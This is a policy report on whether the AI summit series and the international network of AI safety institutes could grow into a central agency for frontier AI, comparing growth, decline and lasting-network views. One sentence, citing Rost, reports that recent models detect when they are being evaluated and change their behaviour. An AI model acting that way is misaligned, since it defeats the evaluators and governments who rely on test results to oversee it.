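# Whether AI safety summits and the network of AI safety institutes can seed a central international agency

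## The summits, the safety institutes and what a central agency would be

Since November 2023, governments have met at a series of international summits on artificial intelligence. A year after the first summit, nine countries and the European Union linked their technical AI institutes in an international network. Neither the summits nor the network is based on a treaty or has permanent staff. Over the same period, scholars and some heads of government have called for a permanent international agency for the most capable AI systems, modelled on the agencies for nuclear energy and civil aviation. If governments create one, they may build on the summits and the network or start afresh. Which is more likely depends partly on what these could contribute to it.

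### The summit series

The UK held the first summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. South Korea (with the UK as co-host), France and India held the next three. Switzerland will host the fifth in Geneva in June 2027 and the United Arab Emirates the sixth in 2028, according to Swissinfo (2026). In their Seoul declaration, published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the leaders described the meetings, fairly accurately, as "a high-level forum to advance discussion on AI governance". Ministers and heads of government meet for a few days with company executives and researchers, and willing governments sign a closing statement that has no legal force. The host picks the title and the theme. France called its meeting the AI Action Summit, and analysts at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, argued in *France's AI Action Summit* that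 the new title marked a move from safety towards the adoption of AI.

Two recent United Nations events sound similar to the summits but are not part of the series. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance opened in Geneva on 6 July 2026, according to Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of 'catastrophic harm'* (2026). Barbados and the UN then held a Special Summit on AI Safety in Bridgetown on 23 November. Secretary-General António Guterres urged states there to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks, with independent oversight, within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

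### The institutes and their Network

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI and studies its risks. Advanced AI, or frontier AI, means systems at least as capable as the most powerful existing ones. The British and American governments announced the first two institutes in November 2023. Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024), in *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, compared these two with Japan's and found that all three were technical bodies inside government, with a mandate for the safety of advanced AI and no regulatory powers. Their main work is safety evaluation, in which they give a model a range of tasks and record what it can do, for instance whether it could help someone mount a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. Companies let the institutes test their models by agreement. An institute that finds something alarming can warn the company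 and its own government, but it cannot keep the model off the market. The EU's AI Office does similar work but, unlike the institutes, also regulates AI across the European Union. In 2024 Araujo and colleagues put the British institute's funding at £100 million until 2030 and the American institute's at $10 million, with around a dozen staff. The British institute is now called the AI Security Institute (AISI), and the American one the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

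These bodies work together in the Network, which has ten members, each represented by an institute or a government office with similar duties: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. In their mission statement, the members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) called it "a forum that brings together technical expertise from around the world". They named four areas of work: research on the risks and capabilities of advanced AI, common practices for testing it, shared ways of interpreting the tests, and the inclusion of countries at all levels of development. The members were careful to promise little. They wrote that they "plan" to act, and they qualified each of the four areas with "as appropriate" or "where appropriate". In December 2025 they renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement,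 Evaluation and Science.

Founding the network took six months. On 21 May 2024, at the Seoul summit, leaders of ten countries and the EU issued the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), which the UK government published. They declared a "shared ambition to develop an international network among key partners" and suggested that cooperation might include exchanging evaluations and sharing information about models. The signatories included Germany and Italy but not Kenya. CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) attributes the change in membership to a September announcement by the US secretaries of commerce and state, which confirmed Kenya as the last of the initial members and left out Germany and Italy.

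The members first met in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November 2024, with the US as chair. They arrived with an agreed mission statement, the results of a first joint test, a joint statement on how to assess the risks of advanced AI, and a research agenda on AI-generated content. They had not yet agreed how to run the Network. According to the launch fact sheet from NIST (2024), the American standards agency that houses the US institute, members would "discuss additional details of governance, structure, and meeting cadence" at the meeting.

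Since then the Network has met alongside other events. Its second meeting took place at the Paris summit, according to the Australian industry department's *Australia signs Paris AI Action Summit statement*. The next coincided with a machine learning conference in Vancouver, and the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) gives the results. Members adopted the new name when they met alongside a conference in San Diego, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* (2025). The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) covers a meeting alongside another conference, in Seoul. Members also planned to meet at the New Delhi summit, scheduled for 16 to 20 February 2026 according to Rediff's *Switzerland to Host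 2027 Global AI Summit in Geneva* (2026). *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), from the Swiss communications office BAKOM, sets out the plans for the next summit.

| Date | Official name or meeting | Host or place | One outcome | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 November 2023 | AI Safety Summit | UK, Bletchley Park | Announcement of the British and American institutes | Araujo and colleagues |
| 21–22 May 2024 | AI Seoul Summit | South Korea, with the UK | Seoul Statement of Intent | UK government |
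| 20–21 November 2024 | First meeting of the Network | US, San Francisco | Mission statement | NIST |
| 10–11 February 2025 | AI Action Summit | France, Paris | Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet | Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources |
| February 2025 | Second meeting of the Network | Paris, at the summit | Second joint test | European Commission |
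| July 2025 | Network meeting | Vancouver, Canada | Third joint test, on AI agents | European Commission |
| December 2025 | Network meeting | San Diego, US | New name, with the UK as Network Coordinator | UK government |
| 16–20 February 2026 (scheduled dates) | India AI Impact Summit | India, New Delhi | Announcement of Geneva as the next venue | Swissinfo |
| Mid-2026 | Network meeting | Seoul, South Korea | First best-practice guidance | UK AI Security Institute |
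| 21–22 June 2027 (planned) | Geneva AI Summit 2027 | Switzerland, Geneva | Announced theme: "Bridging Innovation and Trust" | BAKOM |

The summit series and the Network have a common origin, but the summits are moving to countries outside the Network. The first three summits took place in member countries. The hosts from 2026 to 2028, India, Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates, are not members, so the governments that set the summits' agenda in those years have no institute of their own in the Network.

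### What a central agency would do

In September 2026, Finland's president and Norway's prime minister launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). In it, leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission asked for mandatory testing and a possible international oversight body, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. "Oversight body" can mean many things, so it helps to list the jobs one might do.

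*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), published four months before the Bletchley summit, identified eight functions for international institutions and divided them among four models. A Commission on Frontier AI would assess the science, much as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does. An AI Safety Project would pool researchers and computing power, as the physics laboratory CERN does. A Frontier AI Collaborative would spread access to the technology. An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set international standards, help countries apply them and perhaps monitor compliance.

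In this report, a central agency is a standing international organisation with its own staff, its own budget and a mandate to set rules for advanced AI or to check that they are kept. This is close to the Governance Organization, one of the four institutions that Ho and colleagues describe. A scientific panel or a shared laboratory alone would not qualify. Ho and colleagues wrote before the summit series or the Network existed, and they deliberately left open whether any of the four should be a new body or grow out of an existing one.

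Four of their functions show how far the two forums currently reach: building scientific consensus, setting standards, monitoring compliance and conducting joint research.

The summits and the Network both build some consensus. The early summits led to the International AI Safety Report, an expert assessment, and the governments that signed the Seoul Statement said they would use such assessments to guide and align their policies. The Network works on a narrower subject, the science of testing. The UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists eight points on which the Network's members agreed, including that evaluators should set their objective before they start and should report their methods fully enough for others to repeat the test. It also lists five questions the members had not settled.

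The record on standards is thinner. The summits have produced voluntary commitments, which are public promises that no law or treaty enforces. The best known are the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which AI companies made at Seoul. The Network finished its first best-practice guidance in 2026, but it concerns the quality of measurement. It covers how outside evaluators should choose benchmarks, draw out a model's full abilities and keep proper logs. Most people who ask for an agency have in mind a different kind of standard, one that sets how dangerous a model may be before someone has to stop it.

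Monitoring compliance is the function that neither forum performs at all. Ho and colleagues described several ways to do it. In the mildest, states report on themselves, as they do under the Paris climate agreement. A stricter approach is to examine whether countries have adopted the right rules, as the International Civil Aviation Organization does. Countries have some incentive to comply because other states can close their airspace to flights from places that lack the organization's certification. The most intrusive option is to inspect large data centres, partly on the model of the International Atomic Energy Agency's nuclear inspections. States are harder to persuade as monitoring becomes more intrusive.

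The Network's joint tests have a different purpose from the steps along this range, though they may look like the first of them. In the first joint test, experts led by the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B model on academic knowledge, made-up answers and performance in several languages to learn how small differences in method alter the results. They were not checking whether Meta had complied with any rule, and no international rule applied to it.

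The members' research is joint in the sense that they agreed on an agenda. At San Francisco, governments and philanthropies pledged more than $11 million for work on the risks of AI-generated content. NIST listed $3.8 million from the US development agency, $1.8 million a year from South Korea, about $1.4 million a year from Australia, and the rest from two foundations and a fund supported by AI companies and philanthropists. These add up to $11.3 million, counting one year of the Korean and Australian money. South Korea was to spend its share through its own institute's programme and Australia through its national science agency. The pledges were therefore separate national and private budgets with a common theme, and the Network itself had no money to spend.

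### Institutional thickness and inheritance

That last detail points to a second way of comparing the forums with an agency. Besides asking what a body does, one can ask how much of an organisation's machinery it possesses. Call this its *institutional thickness*. It has five elements:

- a charter, the founding text that fixes the body's purpose and powers;
- a secretariat, the permanent staff who serve all members, keep the records and follow up decisions;
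- a budget that the body itself controls;
- decision rules, which settle how members decide and whom a decision binds;
- a defined membership, so that everyone knows who belongs and how others can join.

Thickness comes in degrees, and a body can have one element without the others. On the day it launched, the Network had a defined list of members, but it had a mission statement instead of a charter and had not yet set its decision rules. Thickness is also distinct from power, since an organisation could have all five elements and only publish statistics. A central agency needs these elements and also a mandate to make rules or check that they are followed.

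A thin forum can still contribute something to a thick organisation. Seeding an agency means passing something on to it, and three kinds of thing can be passed on.

The most tangible thing the institutes could give a central agency is staff and offices. Suppose governments set up an agency based in London in 2030, and the British government transfers sixty of AISI's evaluators to it, along with their building and computers. The agency can test models from its first day because its staff were already testing them at AISI.

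A central agency can adopt the institutes' working methods without taking over their staff or offices. For example, an agency in Nairobi might recruit everyone afresh but use, as its first manual, a procedure for testing AI agents that the Network's members had already agreed on. That would spare it some years of argument about how to test.

A summit can also provide founding authority. Suppose the leaders at the 2028 summit decide to create an agency, appoint a committee to draft its charter and set a date for the first meeting of its members. The agency would owe its existence to that decision, even though the summit had no staff or test protocols to give it.

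To seed a central agency, the summit series or the Network would have to supply at least one of three things: its staff and offices, its working methods, or the decision that founds it. If the UN General Assembly set up an agency in 2030 with new staff, its own methods and its own founding resolution, the summits and the Network would have come before it but not seeded it. The question is which of the three, if any, either could supply.

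## Three views of what the summits and the network can become

Researchers and commentators disagree about what the summits and the Network can become. Some see the two forums as the early stages of an agency and can describe the stages that should follow (the growth view). Others think the project peaked in Seoul in May 2024 and has been losing its purpose since, leaving little for an agency to build on (the decline view). Still others want the Network to last but not to become an agency, because they think loosely connected national bodies would do the work better than a central one (the lasting-network view). Few people hold any of these views without qualification. One of the sharpest critics of the Paris summit hoped the Network would carry on the work, and the researchers who proposed keeping the Network collaborative accepted that it might later grow.

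### Growth: an agency in five phases

Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, offers the most detailed plan for growth. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes an International AI Agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The agency would set safeguards for advanced AI, monitor whether states and companies comply, and spread access to the technology. Belfield wrote the text in September 2024 and posted it in July 2025, so its forecasts predate the Network's first meeting, the Paris summit, and the decisions by the British and American institutes to drop "safety" from their names.

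Belfield argues that governments and companies already have reasons to want common rules for advanced AI. A government with its own rules worries that its methods will fall behind the best available, and that other governments will undercut it by asking less of companies. Companies would rather satisfy one set of testers than a dozen. Once common rules exist, each government will want someone to check that the others apply them. Nobody has to agree to inspections at the outset, because the structures already in place will, in Belfield's words, "generate their own internal incentives and pressures" for going further.

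The early record gave this argument some support. *The AI Summit Series*, from the British research centre GovAI, counts several national institutes among the results of Bletchley and Seoul, along with the first international declaration on the safety of advanced AI. Meetings without their own staff had thus helped create staffed bodies. The Paris summit did not launch a World AI Organization with binding standards, although Anne Bouverot, who headed the summit, had called for it to do so, according to Belfield.

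The plan has five phases. In phase 1, due in 2025, the institutes test the next generation of models, which Belfield expected to include GPT-5 and Claude 4. The tests should show how far such models could help someone carry out a cyberattack or build a biological weapon, and whether governments and companies find the institutes' work useful. This phase requires only access to the models.

Phase 2 develops the Network. It draws on experience from phase 1, since institutes learn where their methods clash by using them. Members set up secure channels to share data and news of planned training runs. They also divide up the research, so that one institute might study biological risks while another studies the inner workings of models. Above all, they agree on procedures. If the institutes agree that steps A to Z are the best way to test for a certain danger, and their countries write those steps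 into domestic regulation, Belfield counts the result as a standard comparable to an IAEA safeguard. The institutes cannot complete this phase alone, because a parliament or regulator has to act before a shared procedure binds any company.

Phase 3 moves to the summits. A shared procedure can measure a danger, but governments have to decide how much of it to accept, and they will struggle to agree on a limit while their testers get different results. At Seoul, governments said they hoped to propose, before the Paris summit, thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe unless mitigated. Sixteen companies promised to publish policies for handling more capable models. Belfield expected later summits to turn such promises into common safeguards, for example by requiring stronger protection against theft as models become more capable. A permanent secretariat would keep the work going between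 summits.

Phase 4, monitoring, needs the safeguards from phase 3 because without them there is nothing to check. It starts with a light check of what a company has published against its promises, its country's rules and the institutes' findings. Later, cryptographic methods could help confirm remotely that a data centre is complying, without revealing the content of its computations.

In phase 5, auditors visit the largest data centres. They might examine randomly chosen chips to see whether anyone has tampered with the remote monitoring, so they need the equipment from phase 4. Belfield treats this as a distant goal; the IAEA's model agreement on inspections came thirteen years after the agency was founded.

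Belfield argues that states would join to get access to chips. Under a companion treaty, the Secure Chips Agreement, members would export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips only to countries that comply with the agency's safeguards. Belfield acknowledges that this works only if training advanced AI continues to require huge numbers of these chips. Because the companies that dominate the supply chain are in the United States and allied countries, which already restrict exports to China, Belfield thinks an agency of American allies without China is more likely than one that includes it.

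Governments do not sign a charter, fix a budget or decide who belongs in any of the five phases of Belfield's plan. Belfield calls the path "stylized", so it would be unfair to demand a date for the founding conference, but the phases explain only how the work of an agency could begin, not how the agency itself would. The IAEA is a precedent for an agency that acquires powers over time, whereas the summits and the Network would first have to become an agency. The IAEA's inspections grew slowly, but it had a statute, which a UN conference approved in 1956 (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025, *International Agreements on AI Safety*).

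*The Future of the AI Summit Series* (2026) gives a more general reason for doubt. In most fields, countries first create an organisation by treaty or agreement, and its secretariat then convenes the summits. For example, the UN climate convention set up the secretariat that organises the annual climate conferences. On the growth view, the summits come first and the organisation follows, which is unusual but not necessarily impossible.

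Another objection concerns what an agency could do once it existed. *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* (Wasil, 2024) looks at how the IAEA and its counterpart for chemical weapons, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), dealt with states that broke the rules. The IAEA found that Iran had violated its obligations and reported it to the UN Security Council. Sanctions followed, and then a deal under which Iran accepted extensive inspections, but the United States badly weakened the deal by withdrawing in 2018. The OPCW suspended Syria's privileges in 2021, but Russia's support for Syria blocked stricter measures in the Security Council. In both cases, the great powers decided how to act on the agency's findings. Belfield's chip agreement is a partial answer because exporters could act without the Security Council, though not easily without the United States.

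Wasil also points out that governments founded the IAEA after everyone had seen the danger of the atomic bomb, while experts still disagree about the danger of advanced AI. Belfield replies that the institutes' tests will produce evidence that settles much of this disagreement. This is reasonable, but it relies heavily on phase 1. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, notes that recent models detect when they are being evaluated and adjust their behaviour. If so, a reassuring test result may be weak evidence of how the model behaves elsewhere, and governments that doubt the danger will have less reason to change their minds.

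### A treaty that would give the institutes a veto

To build a stronger system, Belfield would have practice gradually become rules, while Scholefield and colleagues would start with a treaty and give the institutes legal authority. Their *Conditional AI Safety Treaty*, proposed in March 2025, works in four steps.

1. The institutes set a threshold for training compute, the number of computing operations that go into training a model. They can revise it and add other measures. The EU's AI Act already uses such a threshold, at 10^25 operations.
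2. A developer whose model will exceed the threshold has to accept audits. Institutes or other public bodies test the model during development, with at least partial access to its inner workings. Accredited private firms could examine the developer's security and risk management.
3. The institutes judge whether the model poses an unacceptable risk, through misuse, malfunction or loss of human control.
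4. If they decide that it does, the states that have joined the treaty must make sure that development pauses.

The treaty is conditional because it lets development continue until the institutes find an unacceptable risk, which triggers the pause. States would enforce the treaty, and cloud companies would report how much computing their customers use, so that nobody could train a large model unnoticed. The three authors suggest that an international institution might usefully carry out inspections, since states trust a neutral inspector more than a rival, but the treaty does not depend on one. It would turn the network of institutes into something close to a regulator, with or without a central staff.

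As evidence that this could work, Scholefield and colleagues cite the joint tests that the British and American institutes ran on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The tests show that public bodies can examine leading models and share what they find, but both companies had volunteered, so the tests do not show that an institute's verdict could stop a company. The British institute has said that evaluations cannot yet certify a system as safe. Scholefield and colleagues accept this and would let the institutes also ask for a *safety case*, a structured argument from the developer that the risks stay below a set level.

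The proposal is inconsistent about who bears the burden of proof. It says that the institutes "should be convinced" that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, which puts the burden on the developer. It then says that states must pause development if the institutes determine that the risk *is* unacceptable, which puts the burden on the institutes. If an institute tests a model for two months and cannot tell either way, development should stop under the first rule but may continue under the second. With the science of testing as immature as the proposal says it is, inconclusive results could be the usual case.

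The political conditions are even harder to meet. Scholefield and colleagues write that the treaty would need both the United States and China to be effective. China does not belong to the Network, so judging models under the treaty would require a larger network or a different one. They concede that governments may act only after AI has caused concrete harm, which is partly why they recommend a system for reporting incidents.

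### Decline: the purpose has gone

The decline view begins with a claim about what the summits were for. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who attended the Paris summit, set it out in *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* (2025), an essay for RUSI, a British defence and security think tank. The UN, the OECD and other bodies were already discussing AI's wider effects on society. Bletchley differed in that governments there took seriously the possibility that companies would build artificial general intelligence, a level of AI that many experts think could bring catastrophe. The summits were supposed to strengthen the science of these risks, give companies a venue for presenting and improving their safety plans, and prepare the ground for cooperation between rival states.

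The next premise is that the Paris summit abandoned these aims. Ó hÉigeartaigh writes that the organisers cut out the discussion of risk, and that participants had to present company safety frameworks in hotels around the city. The United States and the UK refused to sign the closing statement. *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell calling the statement's omission of catastrophic risks "negligence of an unprecedented magnitude".

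One bad summit is not enough to show a decline, so the argument also depends on what happened in New Delhi. Alanoca and Okolo (2026) concluded in *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?* that the Indian summit continued what France had begun, "a clear move away from governance and safety" towards innovation and national champions. By their figures, the number of participants grew from 100 at Bletchley to over 1,000 in Paris and 600,000 in New Delhi. Chatham House's *Do AI summits work?* (2026) argues that with so many participants and agendas, a summit's main track cannot produce meaningful agreements on governance, whatever its host intends. If that is right, a more safety-minded host would not be enough to restore the summits' original purpose.

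These critics agree more on the signs of trouble at the summits than on what has been lost, and a summit that satisfied one side would disappoint the other. Alanoca and Okolo want civil society organisations and countries outside the West to have a real say, and they think solidarity and the effects of AI on society were never at the centre of the summits. Ó hÉigeartaigh thinks it would be a mistake to combine these subjects with extreme risk at one summit, because the results would lack substance on both.

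One good reply on behalf of the summits is that a broader agenda can help create an agency, provided that work on safeguards continues alongside it. Belfield, writing before the Paris summit, saw France's emphasis on public access and shared benefits as part of the summits' work. The IAEA promotes nuclear energy as well as inspecting nuclear facilities, and an AI agency that offered only restrictions would attract few members. Ó hÉigeartaigh, however, complains that the work on safeguards did not continue in Paris.

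The other reply is that more than 90 countries, including China and the United States, signed the New Delhi declaration, according to the Global Network Initiative's *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits*. This was a real recovery after the United States refused to sign in Paris, and any future agency would want both countries to sign on. But the signatures prove less than they seem to, because governments readily sign texts that require little of them. The Global Network Initiative also compares the summits to trade shows.

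A separate argument against the Network rests on the difference between AI safety and AI security. *The UK’s Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025), by the human rights law scholar Rachovitsa, defines AI security as protecting AI systems from outside threats and malicious actors. AI safety covers all risks to systems, people and society, including unintended ones. Rachovitsa argues that the British and American institutes now attend only to security. The United States also stayed out of the Network's second and third joint tests. The Australian Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) confirms this for one of these tests, which examined whether models follow safety rules in different languages. It lists as participants every one of the Network's ten members except the United States. Rost describes the Network's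 coordinating function as increasingly nominal.

This argument is serious because a network for sharing AI safety science loses much of its purpose if its two leading members stop working on safety and one of them stops attending.

Later events lend some support to this argument's charge that the Network has narrowed its subject, but the charge that it has stopped functioning looks too strong. Rachovitsa reported in November 2025 that the other members had rejected an American and British proposal to rename the Network. A month later, the members gave it a new name without the word "safety", which the UK government presented as a "re-focus" on the science of measurement. The members then finished their first best-practice guidance in 2026. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how to detect loss of control over AI, finds that leading companies trust the British institute enough to let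 it test their models before release.

Whether the narrowing is a loss depends on what one hopes to build. Rachovitsa regrets it because harms to people and society will go unstudied. Ó hÉigeartaigh thought that cooperation focused tightly on the security of the most advanced models might be the only kind the United States would join. He gave up on the summits but kept some hope for the institutes, proposing that the British and American ones deepen their joint testing and later bring in other allies, perhaps through the Network.

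### A lasting network: better without a centre

Because the summits are crowded, Chatham House recommends that experts and willing governments work out and test solutions in small settings before bringing them to large gatherings. Supporters of a lasting network apply this idea more broadly, and do not see the lack of a central body as a temporary stage.

Klein and Patrick (2024) give the fullest version of this view in *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment. A *regime complex* is a set of overlapping international arrangements in which no body has authority over the others. The one for climate change includes treaties, a scientific panel, funds, UN agencies, small clubs of large economies, and coalitions of cities and companies. Klein and Patrick expect AI to have a regime complex too, and they give three reasons why it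 would suit AI.

Governing AI requires assessing the science, setting standards, sharing the benefits and reducing the dangers to international security, and a body that does one of these jobs well may do another badly. The jobs also call for different participants. Sharing the benefits requires nearly every country, while work on dangerous capabilities may be possible only among a few governments that trust one another. Non-binding agreements can start at once and change as the technology does, whereas treaties take years to negotiate and ratify.

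Klein and Patrick wrote in March 2024, before the Network existed. Shortly before its first meeting, Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024) applied similar reasoning to it in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. They wanted to preserve the Network as "a collaborative platform for technical cooperation" and proposed three tiers of membership. Countries with established institutes would vote, countries with newer programmes would join working groups, and outsiders such as companies and universities would contribute to particular projects. A small secretariat, with staff from the leading institutes, would support the work without becoming powerful itself.

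Their best argument against centralising concerns access to unreleased models. Giving the whole Network this access would be efficient, but Adan and colleagues advise against it for now. The information is commercially valuable and sometimes dangerous, and some members have weaker computer security than others. A company may also be willing to share information with an institute that cannot fine it but hesitate to share it with a group that includes regulators such as the EU's AI Office. Most important, companies probably cooperate with the British and American institutes in part because they operate in those countries and face pressure from their governments. The Network cannot apply such pressure itself, and neither could a central agency unless its members gave it legal authority.

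Adan and colleagues observe that the secretariats of other organisations have started small and expanded, and they say a modest beginning would not prevent this one from doing the same. But they advise against starting with a centre of power.

*Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) examines the history of trade, environmental and other regimes to assess what a field gains and loses when one institution governs it. It identifies considerations on each side, so supporters of both arrangements can cite it.

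| Consideration | What it favours | An example they give |
|---|---|---|
| Political power | A central body | The World Trade Organization (WTO) is so strong that environmental treaties avoid trade measures for fear of clashing with it |
| Cost and participation | A central body | Hundreds of environmental agreements multiply travel and reporting, which burdens poorer states most |
| Speed | Separate bodies | The Kyoto Protocol on climate change took three years to negotiate and eight more to enter into force |
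| Brittleness | Separate bodies | The International Labour Organization struggled in the 1990s to reform how it made rules |
| Many members or strict rules | Separate bodies | Negotiators weakened the Paris climate agreement so that the United States could join |
| Freedom to choose a forum | Either | Rich countries moved talks on intellectual property to forums that suited them, while campaigners left stalled talks to win a ban on landmines |
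| Coordination | Either | Separate trade treaties eventually merged into the WTO, but this took decades |

Cihon and colleagues think an institution's design matters more than its degree of centralisation, and they do not conclude that networks are better. A central body could be worth having if it were well designed, but a bad one could be worse than none because governments would be stuck with it and lose interest in alternatives. That risk is the most persuasive reason for patience. If nobody yet knows how to test advanced AI reliably, an agency founded today might lock in today's poor methods.

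The Network was founded in six months, which is fast by comparison. Much of that speed came from requiring so little of its members. The Network has no binding obligations, while the Kyoto Protocol bound its parties to cut emissions.

The best reply to the lasting-network view is that even voluntary cooperation needs someone to run it. The Future Society, a non-profit, made this case in *Safer together* (2024). It wanted institutes to accept one another's test results, so that a model that had passed in one country would not have to be retested in the next. It also wanted them to respond together to AI failures that cross borders. Both require protocols that somebody maintains between meetings. Specialisation adds another risk, because if one institute leaves biological testing to another and their governments then fall out, the first is left without that testing. *Safer together* recommends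 a central coordinating body for the Network to align research, manage membership and raise money. This would be a secretariat, which is a middle option between an agency and no central body.

Klein and Patrick themselves name two drawbacks of a regime complex. With no one in charge, bodies duplicate some work and leave other work undone, and it becomes hard to hold governments to account. Dissatisfied states can also set up rival bodies, as the United States and China have reason to do. Cihon and colleagues suggest judging such a system by whether it fills gaps in governance without central direction. By that test the results so far are mixed. Since 2023 governments have created institutes, a scientific report and common testing practices in this way, but they have yet to fill the gap in monitoring compliance.

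### Where the views part

The three views differ on six points. Some entries below state what a view must assume, because its supporters do not always address the point directly.

| Disputed point | Growth | Decline | Lasting network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a continuing organisation exist? | The beginnings of one do, in regular meetings and shared methods | Each host can discard what the last one built | The Network is a gathering of bodies, and can be useful as that |
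| Has the purpose drifted? | A wider agenda is compatible with work on safeguards | Yes, since Paris | It matters less, because other forums can take up what the summits drop |
| Do the institutes still do safety work? | They must, since every later phase relies on their tests | The two leading institutes have retreated to security | They must at least share a science of testing |
| Does their joint work need a centre? | Yes, once there are rules to monitor | A centre would not replace lost political will | A small support staff at most |
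| Would the United States and China accept one? | Belfield needs the United States; Scholefield and colleagues need both | Not under present policies | Each country can join the bodies that suit it |
| Have bodies this thin grown into agencies? | It must be possible, even if it is slow | Organisations usually come before their summits | Sometimes, over decades, and nobody need plan for it |

If only the summits have lost their purpose, Belfield's path fails at phase 3, where governments decide how much risk to accept, but the Network can continue its technical work. If the institutes have stopped testing for the most serious dangers, the growth and lasting-network views both fail, because each relies on those tests. Belfield's agency and the conditional treaty would both fail if the United States refused to join. If China refused, only the treaty would fail, since Belfield already expects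 the agency to do without China. The Network could survive either refusal, though without the United States it would lose the government with the most influence over the leading American developers.

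## A summit series without a permanent secretariat

Whether the summits are the beginnings of an organisation depends partly on how much of each summit the host controls. The host's role is easy to see in the preparations for Geneva in June 2027, because the Swiss government has announced its main decisions as it made them.

### How a host gets and runs a summit

No standing body awards the summits, and Switzerland got the fifth by volunteering. During the Paris summit in February 2025, Albert Rösti, the minister for the environment, transport, energy and communications, told journalists that Geneva could hold a summit in 2026, but that the government still had to discuss the idea, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss government minister proposes AI summit in Switzerland*. India took the 2026 summit. In June 2025 the Federal Council, Switzerland's executive, announced that it intended to host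 in 2027 and told two departments to start preparing with India, according to its *Switzerland to host a global summit on artificial intelligence in 2027* (2025). The Council's *AI Summit 2027* (2026) confirmed the offer in January 2026 and said that a final decision would follow at the New Delhi summit, but not who would make it. In New Delhi the Swiss president, Guy Parmelin, said that Switzerland was ready to host and that he looked forward to working with the United Arab Emirates, the host for 2028, Swissinfo reported.

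The host also sets the agenda. In August 2026 the Federal Council chose two priorities for Geneva, the benefits of AI and its trustworthy use, according to ICTjournal's *Le Conseil fédéral fixe le cap du Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). Rösti's department leads the preparations with the departments for foreign affairs and the economy. The Federal Council appointed Fabiola Gianotti, who ran CERN from 2016 to 2025, as the delegate coordinating the work. Her tasks include recruiting high-level participants and prompting "potential initiatives and outcomes", according to BAKOM.

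Outsiders can advise the host government. The Swiss government asked for a workshop in Zurich, where about 40 people from government, business, universities and civil society discussed possible aims for the 2027 Geneva summit, according to Digital Watch's *ICT4Peace hosts workshop to support preparations for Geneva 2027 AI Summit* (2026). France had a more elaborate consultation, with a summit envoy, a steering committee and working groups on five themes, as Partnership on AI's *The AI Action Summit where do we go from here* describes. Neither arrangement binds the next host, which can copy it or start again.

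Each host government was also free to choose its guests, because the series has no list of members. Britain invited 27 countries and the European Union to the ministers' day at Bletchley, and the same 28 took part in Seoul. France then planned for more than 90 countries.

The host pays, with help from sponsors. The Swiss Federal Council estimates that the main event will cost about CHF 6 million and says that sponsors will have no influence over the official agenda or the political outcomes. A year earlier it had assumed that existing budgets and outside contributions would cover everything. A government that pays for a summit will want something in return. Netzwoche's *Bundesrat Albert Rösti und Digitalswitzerland machen die Schweiz fit für den KI-Gipfel* (2026) reports that Federal Councillor Albert Rösti told a business audience in September 2026 that the summit's most important aim is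 to show that Switzerland offers the best basis for investing in AI projects. That is a normal aim for a host, but it means the department in charge of the Geneva summit has no particular reason to ask what became of the promises that companies made in Seoul.

Switzerland prepared its bid with India and expects to work with the Emirates. This is close to a *troika*, in which the previous, current and next hosts coordinate, but it depends on goodwill. The Swiss and Emirati governments are left to decide between themselves what Switzerland hands over in 2027, whether files, contacts or a list of unfinished business.

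### Three ways to staff the series

*The Future of the AI Summit Series*, which Lucia Velasco and 29 co-authors first published in January 2025, just before the Paris summit, is the most thorough attempt to design a sturdier structure for the summits. One co-author, Henry de Zoete, had led the British government's work on the Bletchley summit, and others came from Google DeepMind and Chinese research institutes. Organisers of the earlier summits attended a workshop that informed the memo. It compares three kinds of secretariat.

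The summit series already roughly follows the *light coordination* model, in which the host does nearly everything, perhaps with a small working group or a troika. This costs little and lets the host react quickly to events, but records are patchy and knowledge is lost when the team disbands. Both problems get worse as more countries attend.

A *semi-permanent core team* would stay in place for several summits and work alongside a team that each host appoints. Its members would remember what governments had agreed, and the team could grow if the summits did. Hosts would keep much of their freedom. But somebody would have to fund the team between summits, and it might be less responsive to a host than the host's own staff.

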